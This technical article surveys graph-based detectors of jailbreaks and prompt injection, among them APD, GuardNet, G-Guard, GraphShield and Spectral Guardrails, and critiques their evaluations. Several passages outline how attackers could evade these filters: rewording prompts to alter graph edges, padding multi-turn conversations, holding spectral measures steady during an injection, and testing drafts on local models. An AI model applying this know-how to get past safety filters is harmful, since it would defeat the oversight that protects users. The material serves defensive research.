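# Structural perturbation attacks on graph-based detectors of harmful requests

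## Background: harmful-request detectors, graphs and attackers

A graph-based detector of harmful requests is a filter for a large language model that converts a user's prompt into a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and uses the graph to decide whether the request is harmful. A structural perturbation attack adds, removes or reweights parts of that graph until the decision changes. The graph exists only inside the detector, so an attacker normally has to change it by rewording the prompt or corrupting the detector's training data. Researchers have studied attacks on graph classifiers since about 2018, mostly for social and citation networks. Detectors that apply graph classifiers to prompts are much newer.

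### Jailbreaks and the filter in front of the model

A harmful request asks a model for something its operator forbids, such as help with building a weapon or writing malware. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user aims to circumvent restrictions on what the model may output.

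The same idea has a mathematical form in a survey of filters by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*. The attacker searches over all possible prompts P for one that maximizes

Pr[JUDGE(R, G) = True],

where R is the model's response to P, G is the harmful objective, and JUDGE is a classifier that checks whether R meets G. The formula contains a probability because models sample their answers, and the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

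An input detector examines P before the model processes it and returns "allow" or "block". Other filters monitor the model's internal state while it runs, or check the finished answer. Like a typical input detector, the graph-based GuardNet (Forough, Maheri and Haddadi, 2025) receives the user's text but has no access to the operator's hidden instructions or the model's weights.

Wang and colleagues point out that, with a detector in place, a jailbreak succeeds only if the detector allows the prompt and the model still produces harmful output. The attacker therefore can't reword the prompt freely, because a prompt too garbled for any detector to recognize may also be too garbled for the model to answer well. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of answer quality for two disguises that had worked against an earlier filter. Anthropic's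 model Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a hard science test without a disguise, and 32.3% and 49% with the two disguises. The gap between the two disguises worried the researchers because it suggests that somebody could find another that lowers the score even less.

### What the two kinds of error cost

A false negative is a harmful request that the detector allows. How much harm it does depends on the request and on what the model behind the detector can do. A false positive is a harmless request that the detector blocks. These errors affect ordinary users many times a day.

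*Disentangling Adversarial Prompts* (Fang and Fang, 2026) reports a mean false positive rate of 3.7% for APD, a graph-based detector. If a service received a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, a detector with that rate would block about 37,000 harmless requests a day to catch at most 100 harmful ones. The rate was measured on benchmark prompts, and everyday traffic may well be easier, but with so many harmless requests, operators care about fractions of a percent. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which filter both prompts and answers, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues considered those figures an obstacle to deployment and reduced the refusal rate to 0.05%.

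Setting the threshold is a policy choice, and operators revise it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In August 2026 it cut those blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A false positive can also be less disruptive than an outright refusal. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models and passes most flagged requests to a less capable model.

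Published false positive rates are hard to compare because they depend on which harmless prompts the testers chose and what they counted as a false positive. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 0.1% to 2.2% for four detectors on one set of harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports 26% for a guard model on a different set of 100. That 26% includes every harmless prompt that didn't get an answer, and the unprotected model refused 8%.

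A detector that blocks every request is impossible to evade, so a claim that one detector is harder to fool than another means little unless both have about the same false positive rate. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), the detector Llama Guard rejected more attacks than two other detectors did, but it also rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while the others rejected one and three.

### A prompt as a graph

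A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. An edge can carry a weight, a number for how strong the connection is. Take the sentence "The old baker sells warm bread" and make a node of each word except "The". Join two words with an edge of weight 1 if they belong together grammatically: old–baker, baker–sells, sells–bread, warm–bread. Then add an edge of weight 0.5 between "baker" and "bread", because their meanings are related. The adjacency matrix A lists the weights, with a zero wherever two words have no edge:

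| | old | baker | sells | bread | warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **old** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **baker** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **sells** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **bread** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **warm** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix is symmetric because an edge from "baker" to "bread" is also an edge from "bread" to "baker". A node's degree is the sum of its row, which is 2.5 for "baker" and "bread", 2 for "sells", and 1 for each adjective. Some detectors work with the Laplacian, which is a matrix built from A and the degrees, and with its eigenvalues. Others give the graph to a graph neural network (GNN).

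A GNN starts with some features for each node. In a real detector these are hundreds of numbers that encode the word's meaning in context. A single number will do here: 1 if the word names a food, 0 if it doesn't. In one round of message passing, every node replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbors' values. If h_i is the value at node i, w_ij the weight of the edge between i and j, and d_i the degree of i, a simple version of the rule is

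new h_i = (h_i + Σ_j w_ij h_j) / (1 + d_i).

For "baker" that gives (0 + 0.5 × 1) / 3.5, or about 0.14. The word isn't a food, but its value is now above zero because it is connected to "bread". A second round would also raise the value of "old", which has no edge to "bread".

To reach a single verdict, the detector pools the five numbers into one, most simply by taking their mean. Suppose this toy detector flags a sentence as being about food when the mean exceeds 0.24. The last column of the table shows the same calculation after someone deletes the baker–bread edge.

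| Word | Start | After one round | After one round, without baker–bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| baker | 0 | 0.143 | 0 |
| sells | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| bread | 1 | 0.286 | 0.333 |
| warm | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| **Mean** | 0.200 | **0.252** | **0.233** |

With the edge the detector flags the sentence, and without it the sentence passes, although the food word is still there. That is a structural perturbation with a budget of one edge. Nobody can delete the edge by hand, of course, but "The old man sells warm bread" has much the same effect, since "man" and "bread" aren't related in meaning. (In a real detector the new word would bring new features as well, and those could push the score either way.)

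GuardNet, by Forough and colleagues, follows the same steps with learned components. It runs two rounds of message passing, weighting each neighbor by learned attention, then averages over all the nodes. A final layer turns the average into a probability that the prompt is adversarial, and the detector flags the prompt if that probability exceeds a threshold.

### One label per graph, or one per node

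A prompt detector performs graph classification, which means giving a single label to a whole graph. Node classification gives every node its own label, such as marking each account in a social network as genuine or fake. GuardNet does some of both. After it flags a prompt, another network labels the individual tokens (words or pieces of words) so that the system can mask the suspicious ones.

Most research on attacking GNNs concerns node classification. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) lists many attacks on that task but few that apply to graph classification. Those few include RL-S2V and ReWatt, which add and delete edges. The difference matters when applying results to prompts, because an attacker in a social network controls a few accounts in a graph that other people built, whereas someone writing a prompt controls all of it. Prompt graphs are also small. The baker–bread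 edge was one of five, and a single edge among the millions in a social network would rarely matter as much.

Much of the attack literature lets the attacker flip any edge directly. According to *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026), this requires permission to alter existing parts of the graph, which real attackers often lack. That is one reason some researchers study node injection, where the attacker only adds new nodes. With prompts, by contrast, the attacker may change any word but has to find words that produce the desired edges.

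### What the attacker can do and what the attacker knows

A threat model describes what an attacker can access, know and try. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained detector. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data to produce a faulty detector. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) calls evasion easier to launch because it relies only on test data. This is clearly true for prompts, since anyone with an account can submit one. Backdoor attacks require access to both the training data and the input, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later includes the same pattern in a prompt.

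Poisoning also works differently for prompts than in most of the graph literature. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes an attacker who poisons "the training graph", but a prompt detector is trained on many graphs. Fang and Fang trained theirs on 14,700 prompts, each with its own graph. A poisoner would have to add bad examples to the training set or cause good ones to be mislabeled.

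Attackers also differ in what they know. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing and can at most send queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. For example, they may know the architecture but not the trained weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, used mainly to show how a system holds up in the worst case. According to *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), most attacks on GNNs require full or partial knowledge of the model, and only a few use queries alone.

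The term "black-box" is used loosely. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) allows a black-box attacker to see the input data and sometimes the model's predictions, while *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) notes that definitions vary and adopts a strict one that forbids any probing of the model. An attacker without access to the target model can also train a surrogate to stand in for it and hope that whatever fools the surrogate also fools the target.

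For prompt detectors, gray-box is probably the most realistic case. GuardNet builds its graphs with a publicly available language encoder and a grammatical parser, so someone who knew the design could reconstruct the graph of any draft prompt and would lack only the trained weights. Users can also learn the detector's verdict from queries when a flagged request visibly falls back to a weaker model, as on Anthropic's Fable models.

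Attacks on a detector can be fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack is a set of prompts written or generated beforehand, without reference to the detector under test. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and optimizes against it. Forough and colleagues report that GuardNet reaches an F1 score (a combined measure of how many attacks a detector catches and how many of its alarms are right) of 99.8% on one collection of jailbreaks. But automated programs produced those jailbreaks by working against a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, without GuardNet in place. The paper's threat model assumes that the attacker has unlimited queries to the deployed system, but in its experiments the attacker never uses them against the filter.

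Cunningham and colleagues tested their filters, which are not graph-based, against adaptive human attackers and counted serious vulnerabilities per query. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to a newer one, which reads the model's answer together with the prompt. Two is a small count for estimating a rate, but the time attackers needed also suggests that the newer system is harder to break. A jailbreak that worked on every target question took an average of 27 hours to find against the older system, while the only one found against the newer system took 100 hours. The researchers still say that no defense is perfectly robust.

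### Structure against words

Fang and Fang think a detector that uses structure is harder to fool than one that uses words. They write that their detector "captures global semantic relationships rather than relying on local patterns", which should make it robust when the wording changes. The idea has some appeal, since a synonym replaces one word and may leave most of the relations among the others unchanged. They also tested the detector on 1,000 new adversarial prompts, with kinds of paraphrase and obfuscation that were absent from its training data. It detected 89.7% of them, compared with 92.3% on the standard test sets and 55.3% for a keyword filter.

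However, those 1,000 prompts were a fixed attack, and a keyword filter is a weak baseline. There is also reason to expect the opposite result, because the detector computes every edge from the words. An attacker who chooses the words can therefore influence every edge, and one new word can shift several edges at once. A fair test would compare a graph-based detector with a good text classifier at the same false positive rate, let the attacker study both, and count how many word changes or queries the attacker needs to evade each.

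## How detectors turn a prompt into a graph

Most graph-based detectors build the graph from the words of the prompt. Some also link the prompt to earlier turns of the conversation or to an external knowledge base. A few instead build the graph from a record of how the language model processes the prompt.

The parts of a graph an attacker can change depend on what the graph is built from. If it is built only from the prompt's text, the attacker controls all of it. If it also includes outside knowledge, the operator supplies that knowledge, and the attacker can influence only which pieces of it the detector retrieves. A graph of the model's internal activity is probably harder to steer, because the attacker can change it only through the model's computation, which also has to produce the answer the attacker wants.

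### Graphs built from the words of a prompt

APD (short for Adversarial Prompt Disentanglement), which Fang and Fang published in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, makes a node of every token or phrase. A pretrained language encoder such as BERT converts each token into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The weight of the edge between tokens i and j is the cosine similarity of their embeddings e_i and e_j:

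w_ij = (e_i · e_j) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_j‖).

The weight is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If "baker" had the embedding (1, 2) and "bread" had (2, 1), the weight would be (2 + 2) / 5 = 0.8. BERT computes each embedding from the whole sentence, so replacing "baker" also changes the embeddings of "sells" and "warm" and can shift every weight in the graph a little.

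APD uses these weights to compute the Laplacian L = D − A, where A is the adjacency matrix and D has the node degrees on its diagonal. It then computes the Laplacian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The second-smallest eigenvalue, called the algebraic connectivity or λ2, is low when the graph is easy to cut in two. Its eigenvector, the Fiedler vector, indicates where to cut. Fang and Fang expect the malicious tokens in a prompt to be closely connected to one another, so that a cut would separate them from the benign tokens. Their mathematical argument for using λ2 in this way contains errors. Their expectation is plausible for a jailbreak that wraps a harmful request in an unrelated story. But a harmless prompt that asks for a bread recipe and then for help with a tax form also falls into two parts, and a blunt harmful request about a single subject may not.

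APD also uses a second network, a variational autoencoder, which compresses the embeddings into 128 numbers and learns to separate adversarial from benign content. A small transformer combines those numbers with the graph's spectral features and classifies the prompt. If it flags the prompt, APD removes or rephrases the parts it identifies as malicious and forwards the rest to the model.

Anyone rebuilding APD's graph for a draft prompt would have to guess some details. Fang and Fang don't specify which pairs of tokens get an edge, and they call the graph directed although cosine similarity is the same in both directions.

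The design of GuardNet, the detector by Forough and colleagues, is easier to reproduce. Each token has edges to the tokens right before and after it and to its grammatical partners, such as a verb's subject. It also has edges to the 32 tokens it draws on most, as measured by the attention weights of an encoder called Longformer. A rewording can change one kind of edge and leave another intact. If "The old baker sells warm bread" becomes "The old baker happily sells warm bread", the neighbor edge between "baker" and "sells" disappears and two new ones replace it. The grammatical edge between them stays, because "baker" is still the subject.

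If a prompt has 32 tokens or fewer, however, the top 32 for each token include all the others, so GuardNet connects every pair (unless its attention window is set very narrow). Forough and colleagues pool all the edges into one set, so the neighbor and grammar edges add nothing. All 20-token prompts, for example, have the same edges. An attacker can change the edges only by changing the prompt's length, and the detector has only the node features to tell a harmful prompt from a harmless one.

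*Beyond Mere Token Analysis* (Kaul, Saibewar and Babar, 2025) uses hypergraphs, in which a single edge can join any number of nodes. Its detector is designed for persuasion attacks, which use appeals to authority or emotion to get a model to comply. Such prompts tend to return to earlier points, so the researchers expect their hypergraphs to contain more cycles than the tree-like hypergraphs of benign prompts.

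These detectors form hyperedges in two ways. They slide a window along the text and group the tokens inside it at each position into a hyperedge. They also group each token with all the tokens whose embeddings lie within a fixed radius of its own. The distance between two tokens is the number of hyperedges in the shortest chain connecting them, where consecutive hyperedges must share a minimum number of tokens.

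With a window of two words and a minimum overlap of one, getting from "old" to "bread" in "old baker sells warm bread" takes four hyperedges: old–baker, baker–sells, sells–warm and warm–bread. If the embeddings of "baker" and "bread" are close enough to form another hyperedge, it takes only two: old–baker and baker–bread. Replacing "baker" with "man" probably brings the distance back to four.

To compare two prompts, the detector estimates a version of the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which measures how much the distances in one hypergraph must change to match those in the other. A support vector machine, which classifies by similarity to labeled examples, then labels the new prompt. The estimates are slow to compute, and the time for one comparison grows with roughly the cube of the prompt's length, so a prompt twice as long takes about eight times as long to compare.

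Kaul and colleagues argue that the Hausdorff distance, on which their measure builds, is robust to small perturbations and can therefore handle simple rephrasing. They also describe it as sensitive to outliers, such as rare words with few related words around them, and consider this useful for a defense. An attacker could exploit the same sensitivity, since adding an outlier takes one word. The robustness claim also covers only small changes in distance, and a small change in wording can cause a large one. In the example, one ordinary noun doubled a distance from two to four.

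They report that the method clearly outperforms generic defenses against persuasion attacks and comes close to specialized defenses against machine-generated attacks. They also prove a bound on the classifier's error for unseen prompts, but such a bound concerns average performance and doesn't cover prompts written to defeat the classifier.

Researchers have also built word graphs to detect prompt injection, an attack that plants new instructions in the text a model receives. *A Novel GNN based Approach for Detection of Prompt Injection Attacks* combines a graph of related words with transformer embeddings and sentiment analysis.

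### How well the text graphs performed

Fang and Fang tested APD on three collections totaling 21,000 prompts and kept 15% of each for the final test. APD detected 91.2%, 93.5% and 92.3% of the adversarial prompts, or 92.3% on average. The strongest of four rival methods, a language model fine-tuned on adversarial prompts, detected 86.7%. Its false positive rate was 6.0%, compared with 3.7% for APD, so APD's higher detection rate didn't come simply from flagging more prompts.

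They also retrained APD without some of its parts. Without the graph features, detection fell to 85.3% and false positives rose to 5.5%. Without the autoencoder, detection fell further, to 82.7%. So the graph features add about seven percentage points to a detector that already works fairly well from the embeddings. An attacker who scrambles the graph could still push detection below 85.3%, because that score comes from a detector trained without graph features, and one trained to rely on them could do worse when they are misleading.

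Fang and Fang's description of JailbreakBench, one of their test collections, doesn't match the benchmark known by that name. They describe it as 2,500 adversarial and 2,500 benign prompts, and credit it to a 2023 survey of jailbreaking techniques. The benchmark is a 2024 work by Chao and colleagues, and it's far smaller. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs*, count 400 questions in JailbreakBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, combined, of which only 100 are benign. Fang and Fang may have generated many variants of each original question, but they don't describe doing so.

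The 91.2% therefore isn't comparable with other results on JailbreakBench, and if variants of one question ended up in both the training and the test data, the test was easier than it looks. The sources for the other two collections are no clearer, since Fang and Fang credit one to a study of toxic language and the other to a paper about a defense.

The separate test on 1,000 new prompts avoids some of these problems. It used 400 role-playing prompts (90.5% detected), 300 with injected code (88.7%) and 300 in various languages (89.3%). A method that clusters embeddings detected about 70%. Fang and Fang give no detection rate on these prompts for the fine-tuned language model, which would have been the most informative comparison. The attack prompts were also fixed, and nobody tried to change λ2 on purpose.

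For GuardNet, Forough and colleagues generated attacks with two programs. PLeak searches for queries that make a model output its hidden instructions, and they applied it to sentences from financial news and film reviews. LLM-Fuzzer mutates 77 handwritten jailbreak templates and combines them with 100 unsafe questions. The rival detector, TextDefense, measures how unevenly the words of a text contribute to a classifier's decision.

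| Test set | GuardNet precision | GuardNet recall | GuardNet F1 | TextDefense F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak, financial news | 90.3% | 100.0% | 94.8% | 72.1% |
| PLeak, film reviews | 97.9% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 79.1% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 66.4% |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags. On a test set that is half attacks, a program that flags everything gets an F1 score of 66.7%. TextDefense was therefore useless on LLM-Fuzzer, and beating it there proves little. GuardNet's financial news result is also weaker than it looks. About half of that test set is attacks, so 90.3% precision with perfect recall means that GuardNet flagged about 11% of the harmless sentences.

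A detector can score well for the wrong reason if the attacks and the harmless prompts differ in an obvious way, such as topic or length. A detector is unlikely to rely on topic on the PLeak sets, because Forough and colleagues made each attack from a benign prompt and labeled every token that differed from it as adversarial. It may well rely on length, since they don't report prompt lengths for each class.

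It's hard to rule out any explanation for GuardNet's results on LLM-Fuzzer. The templates and unsafe questions are both used to make attacks, and Forough and colleagues don't say what the benign prompts were. The inputs were much longer than those in the PLeak sets, and GuardNet took 789 milliseconds per prompt instead of 39 to 52. If the benign prompts were short questions, counting tokens might have been enough to tell them from attacks. The researchers also don't mention keeping prompts from the same template together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, GuardNet may only have had to recognize 77 templates from its training data.

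In their test of how well GuardNet transfers to new material, a version trained on film reviews surprisingly got a higher F1 score on financial news (99.0%) than one trained on financial news (94.8%). The most likely explanation is that PLeak leaves similar traces in both kinds of text and the detector learned to spot them. That's useful against PLeak but may not help against an attack that leaves different traces.

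In 2026, Forough and colleagues published new results on six benchmarks, this time comparing against stronger baselines. These included BERT and RoBERTa, standard text classifiers that don't use a graph.

| Detector | F1 on JailbreakBench | F1 on LLM-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| GuardNet | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| BERT | 89.4% | 78.0% |
| TextDefense | 69.7% | 66.3% |

GuardNet's score on LLM-Fuzzer is almost ten points lower than in the 2025 paper, and the researchers don't explain why. Still, this is the best published evidence for text graphs, because GuardNet beats a competent text classifier by 5 points on one benchmark and 11 on the other. But the edges may not be responsible for the gain, because GuardNet takes its node features from Longformer, which already combines information from the whole prompt, and the comparison doesn't use the same encoder without a graph.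 Neither the paper nor the newer results include a test of GuardNet with one kind of edge removed or with no edges. Such tests would take little compute, and without them nobody knows how much an attacker would gain by disturbing the grammar edges, for example.

### Conversations and outside knowledge

Huang and colleagues built G-Guard to detect attacks that span several turns. Each question looks harmless alone, but together they lead the model toward something it should refuse. A filter that checks one message at a time is unlikely to catch these attacks.

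G-Guard represents each question as a query node. A tool called GraphRAG extracts the entities a question mentions and the relations between them, and G-Guard connects the query node to those entities. It then merges the new graph with the graph of the earlier turns. Suppose a user asks who invented the baguette and, two turns later, what flour a baguette needs. Both query nodes have an edge to "baguette", so two rounds of message passing carry information from the first question to the second. If the user instead asks what flour "it" needs, the second query node has that edge only if GraphRAG resolves "it" to "baguette".

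G-Guard also adds a labeled question from a database to the graph. To choose it, G-Guard averages the questions in the conversation, giving more weight to those that seem important, and searches the database of short questions for the one closest in meaning. The chosen question becomes a new node whose text begins "It is harmful" or "It is benign". An edge connects this node to the current query, weighted by their similarity. A graph convolutional network, a simple type of GNN, then classifies the current query.

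The test conversations came from ActorAttack, a program that expands a single question into a series of innocent-looking ones. On JailbreakBench, half of the test cases were benign. In the first version of the paper, G-Guard's accuracy there was 0.53 without the retrieved question, barely better than chance, and 0.76 with it. Recall rose from 0.71 to 0.79, but most of the improvement came from fewer false positives. The reported precision and recall imply that G-Guard flagged about 66% of the benign cases without the retrieved question and about 26% with it, which is still far too many for a public service.

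G-Guard scored a perfect 1.0 on HarmBench, both with and without retrieval. The HarmBench cases must all have been harmful, because accuracy and recall are identical for every detector tested, including one that caught nothing and scored zero on both. A detector that flags everything would therefore also have scored 1.0, so the result doesn't show how G-Guard handles ordinary users' requests.

The gain from retrieval may be partly an artifact of the test. Huang and colleagues took the questions for both their reference database and their test conversations from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and GPT-4o, and they don't mention excluding the test questions from the database. If the original question was in the database with its label, G-Guard could sometimes look up the right answer. Accuracy was only 0.76, so the lookup evidently failed fairly often. Retrieval could also mislead the detector when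 the closest question is on the same topic but has the opposite label. A convincing test would remove from the database every question used to make a test conversation and measure the gain again.

An attacker can try to word a prompt so that G-Guard retrieves a benign reference question, but can't change the operator's labels without corrupting the database. G-Guard's other defense is its memory of the conversation, but when the graph grows too large, it keeps only the nodes connected to the questions with the highest attention scores. Huang and colleagues tested conversations of up to ten turns and found only a slight decline in recall. They acknowledge, though, that G-Guard may lose important context in very long conversations, especially when the harmful intent is spread over many turns. An attacker could deliberately cause this by padding the conversation with unrelated questions.

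*KG-DF* (2025) uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts, that combines safety-related and general information. The system extracts keywords from the prompt, matches them to entries in the graph and passes the related facts to the language model. These facts are meant to guide the model toward a safer answer, but the system doesn't block anything itself. An attacker can choose the keywords but not edit the facts, and the facts the model receives depend on how those keywords match the graph. The researchers use a semantic parser instead of ordinary entity extraction because it matches prompts to the graph more reliably. They report better protection with no loss of general usefulness.

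### Graphs of the model's internal activity

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and in each layer every token gathers information from other tokens. Detectors can represent this flow of information as a graph. *GraphShield* (Dong, Yi and colleagues, ICLR 2026) does this with token–layer graphs. If each node stands for one token at one layer, a 50-token prompt in a model with 32 layers gives 1,600 nodes. GraphShield extracts structural and semantic features from the graph at several scales and uses them to detect jailbreaks.

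Dong and colleagues report that, with GraphShield, 1.9% of jailbreaks succeeded on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and 7.8% on Vicuna-7B-v1.5. Refusal rates on benign prompts were 7.1% and 6.8%, respectively. If the models themselves made some of those refusals, the detector's own false positive rate is lower, but refusing about 7% of benign prompts is still high for a public service. Both models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026.

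*Spectral Guardrails* studies prompt injection using a graph with tokens as nodes and attention weights as edges. The researchers claim to prove that a successful injection "must collapse the algebraic connectivity of the attention graph". If that were true without conditions, an attacker couldn't hide the collapse without making the injection fail. The website of the machine learning conference ICML lists the paper without naming a track or workshop.

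A small example shows why the claim needs conditions. Let S be the system's instructions, I the injected text and R the model's response. Write a for the attention weight between S and R, b for the weight between I and R, and c for the weight between S and I. For a graph with these three nodes,

λ2 = a + b + c − √(a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca).

Suppose the response normally draws mostly on the system's instructions, with a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3. Then λ2 is about 0.74. If an injection succeeds, the response now draws mostly on the injected text, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. The formula is symmetric in a and b, so the connectivity λ2 is still about 0.74.

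Real attention graphs are much larger, but λ2 still measures only how well connected the graph is, not which nodes hold the legitimate instructions. Attention weights also show only how much one token attends to another, not what information passes between them. A proof that every successful injection lowers λ2 therefore needs a further assumption, perhaps in its definition of a successful injection or a "healthy" graph. The theorem then covers only the injections that fit that assumption, and an adaptive attacker would look for one that doesn't.

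The experiments show that the signal is useful, but they don't settle whether collapse is unavoidable, since a test set may contain failed injections as well as harmless prompts with low connectivity. Across seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters, a classifier that combines several measurements from each layer reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt.) On the benchmark where attacks have the least distinctive vocabulary, the classifier scored 0.965, slightly above the 0.951 scored by TF-IDF, a simple method from the 1970s based on word counts. The researchers argue that clues from vocabulary disappear when an attacker paraphrases. They may be right, but they would need to test paraphrased attacks to show that their own signal survives.

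*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues) also supports the idea that injections disturb attention. It found that during an injection, certain attention heads (parts of a layer that compute their own attention weights) shift their focus from the original instruction to the injected one. This is the change from a = 0.8 to a = 0.2 in the example. A detector given the location of the original instruction can measure the shift directly, even when λ2 stays the same.

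It's also unclear whether disturbances in attention are specific to attacks. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026), a separate paper despite the similar title, uses the structure of attention to detect hallucinations when AI agents use tools. If the same measurements react to both injections and ordinary mistakes, an alarm may only mean that something has gone wrong. An operator might still want to know, but a user whose request was blocked because of such an alarm would have reason to complain.

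*SpectralGuard* (2026) handles a similar claim more carefully. This detector protects state space models, which carry a running memory from token to token, against inputs that destroy the memory. It monitors the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the matrix that updates the memory, and raises an alarm when the radius falls below a threshold. The researchers prove that it catches every attack that pushes the radius below that threshold, but they present the claim that every effective attack does so as an empirical assumption. Their evidence includes a correlation of 0.49 between the radius and the model's accuracy, so the radius accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. They concede that an attack might damage the memory without changing the radius, for example by changing the directions of the eigenvectors.

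An attacker who wants to keep λ2 steady during an injection faces a similar task. The abstracts of GraphShield and Spectral Guardrails don't mention any test against such an attacker. With open-weight models such as LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, the attacker can run the same model locally, compute the internal graph for each draft of a prompt, and keep the drafts whose graphs look normal. With a closed model, the attacker can't do this and needs queries or a surrogate.

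## What the graph spectrum measures and how far one edit moves it

The spectrum of a graph is the list of its Laplacian's eigenvalues. A spectral intent classifier such as APD relies partly on these eigenvalues, and how far a small edit can move them depends mostly on how dense the graph is. If a prompt's words form two groups with a single link between them, one new edge can double λ2, the second-smallest eigenvalue, and deleting the link reduces it to zero. If every word has an edge to every other word, changing a single edge hardly moves λ2, but one out-of-place word can cut it by more than 90%.

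### The Laplacian and its eigenvalues

For "The old baker sells warm bread", the Laplacian L = D − A (degrees minus edge weights) looks like this:

| | old | baker | sells | bread | warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **old** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **baker** | −1 | 2.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **sells** | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **bread** | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 2.5 | −1 |
| **warm** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

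Give each word i a number x_i. The Laplacian then measures how much these numbers differ across the edges:

xᵀLx = Σ w_ij (x_i − x_j)²,

where the sum runs over all edges. If every word has the same number, the sum is zero. That is why the smallest eigenvalue, λ1, is zero and its eigenvector has equal entries. To get λ2, require the numbers to average zero and their squares to add up to one, and make the sum as small as possible. The minimum is λ2, and the numbers that achieve it are the Fiedler vector.

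For the baker sentence, λ2 is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The Fiedler vector is 0.65 for "old", 0.27 for "baker", 0 for "sells", −0.27 for "bread" and −0.65 for "warm". Its signs separate "old" and "baker" from "warm" and "bread", with "sells" on the boundary.

*The Laplacian Spectrum of Graphs* (Mohar, 1991) explains that if no weight is negative, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces in the graph. So λ2 is above zero exactly when the graph is in one piece.

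The eigenvalues don't depend on which word sits at which node. de Lara and Pineau (2018), in *A Simple Baseline Algorithm for Graph Classification*, count this as a major benefit, because a classifier doesn't have to account for the order of the nodes. But it also means that two sentences on unrelated subjects have the same spectrum if their edges form the same pattern. Mohar notes that almost all trees (graphs without cycles) also share their spectrum with a graph that has a different pattern of edges, and the grammatical structure of a sentence is usually a tree.

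λ2 alone is also a weak feature, at least for molecules. de Lara and Pineau classified chemical compounds and proteins by the smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. On a balanced set of compounds with and without anti-cancer activity, accuracy was 58.2% with one eigenvalue and 75.5% with ten. On a set of enzymes and other proteins, one eigenvalue gave 57.2%, slightly worse than always guessing the larger class. An attacker who matches λ2 to that of a harmless prompt may therefore still have to deal with the other eigenvalues.

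### Cheeger's inequality in its two forms

Cheeger's inequality relates the second eigenvalue to how few edges must be removed to split a graph in two, relative to the size of the parts. It has two forms, which Fang and Fang mix up in their argument for APD.

Take a set S of nodes, and let |∂S| be the total weight of the edges between S and the other nodes. One way to judge a cut is to divide |∂S| by the number of nodes on the smaller side. The lowest ratio over all cuts is the isoperimetric number, i(G). It satisfies

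λ2/2 ≤ i(G) ≤ √(2Δλ2),

where Δ is the largest degree in the graph. Kempton, Muthuprakash and Zaitzeff (2026), in *Nordhaus-Gaddum upper bounds for graph connectivity parameters*, give this version and credit it to Mohar.

The other way is to divide |∂S| by the sum of the degrees on whichever side has the smaller sum. The lowest such ratio is the Cheeger constant, h(G). It belongs with the normalized Laplacian, which is D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2). If ν2 is the second-smallest eigenvalue of that matrix, then

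ν2/2 ≤ h(G) ≤ √(2ν2).

Chung's *Laplacians of graphs and Cheeger inequalities* proves this form and extends it to weighted graphs. This form has no Δ because the normalization already divides out the degrees.

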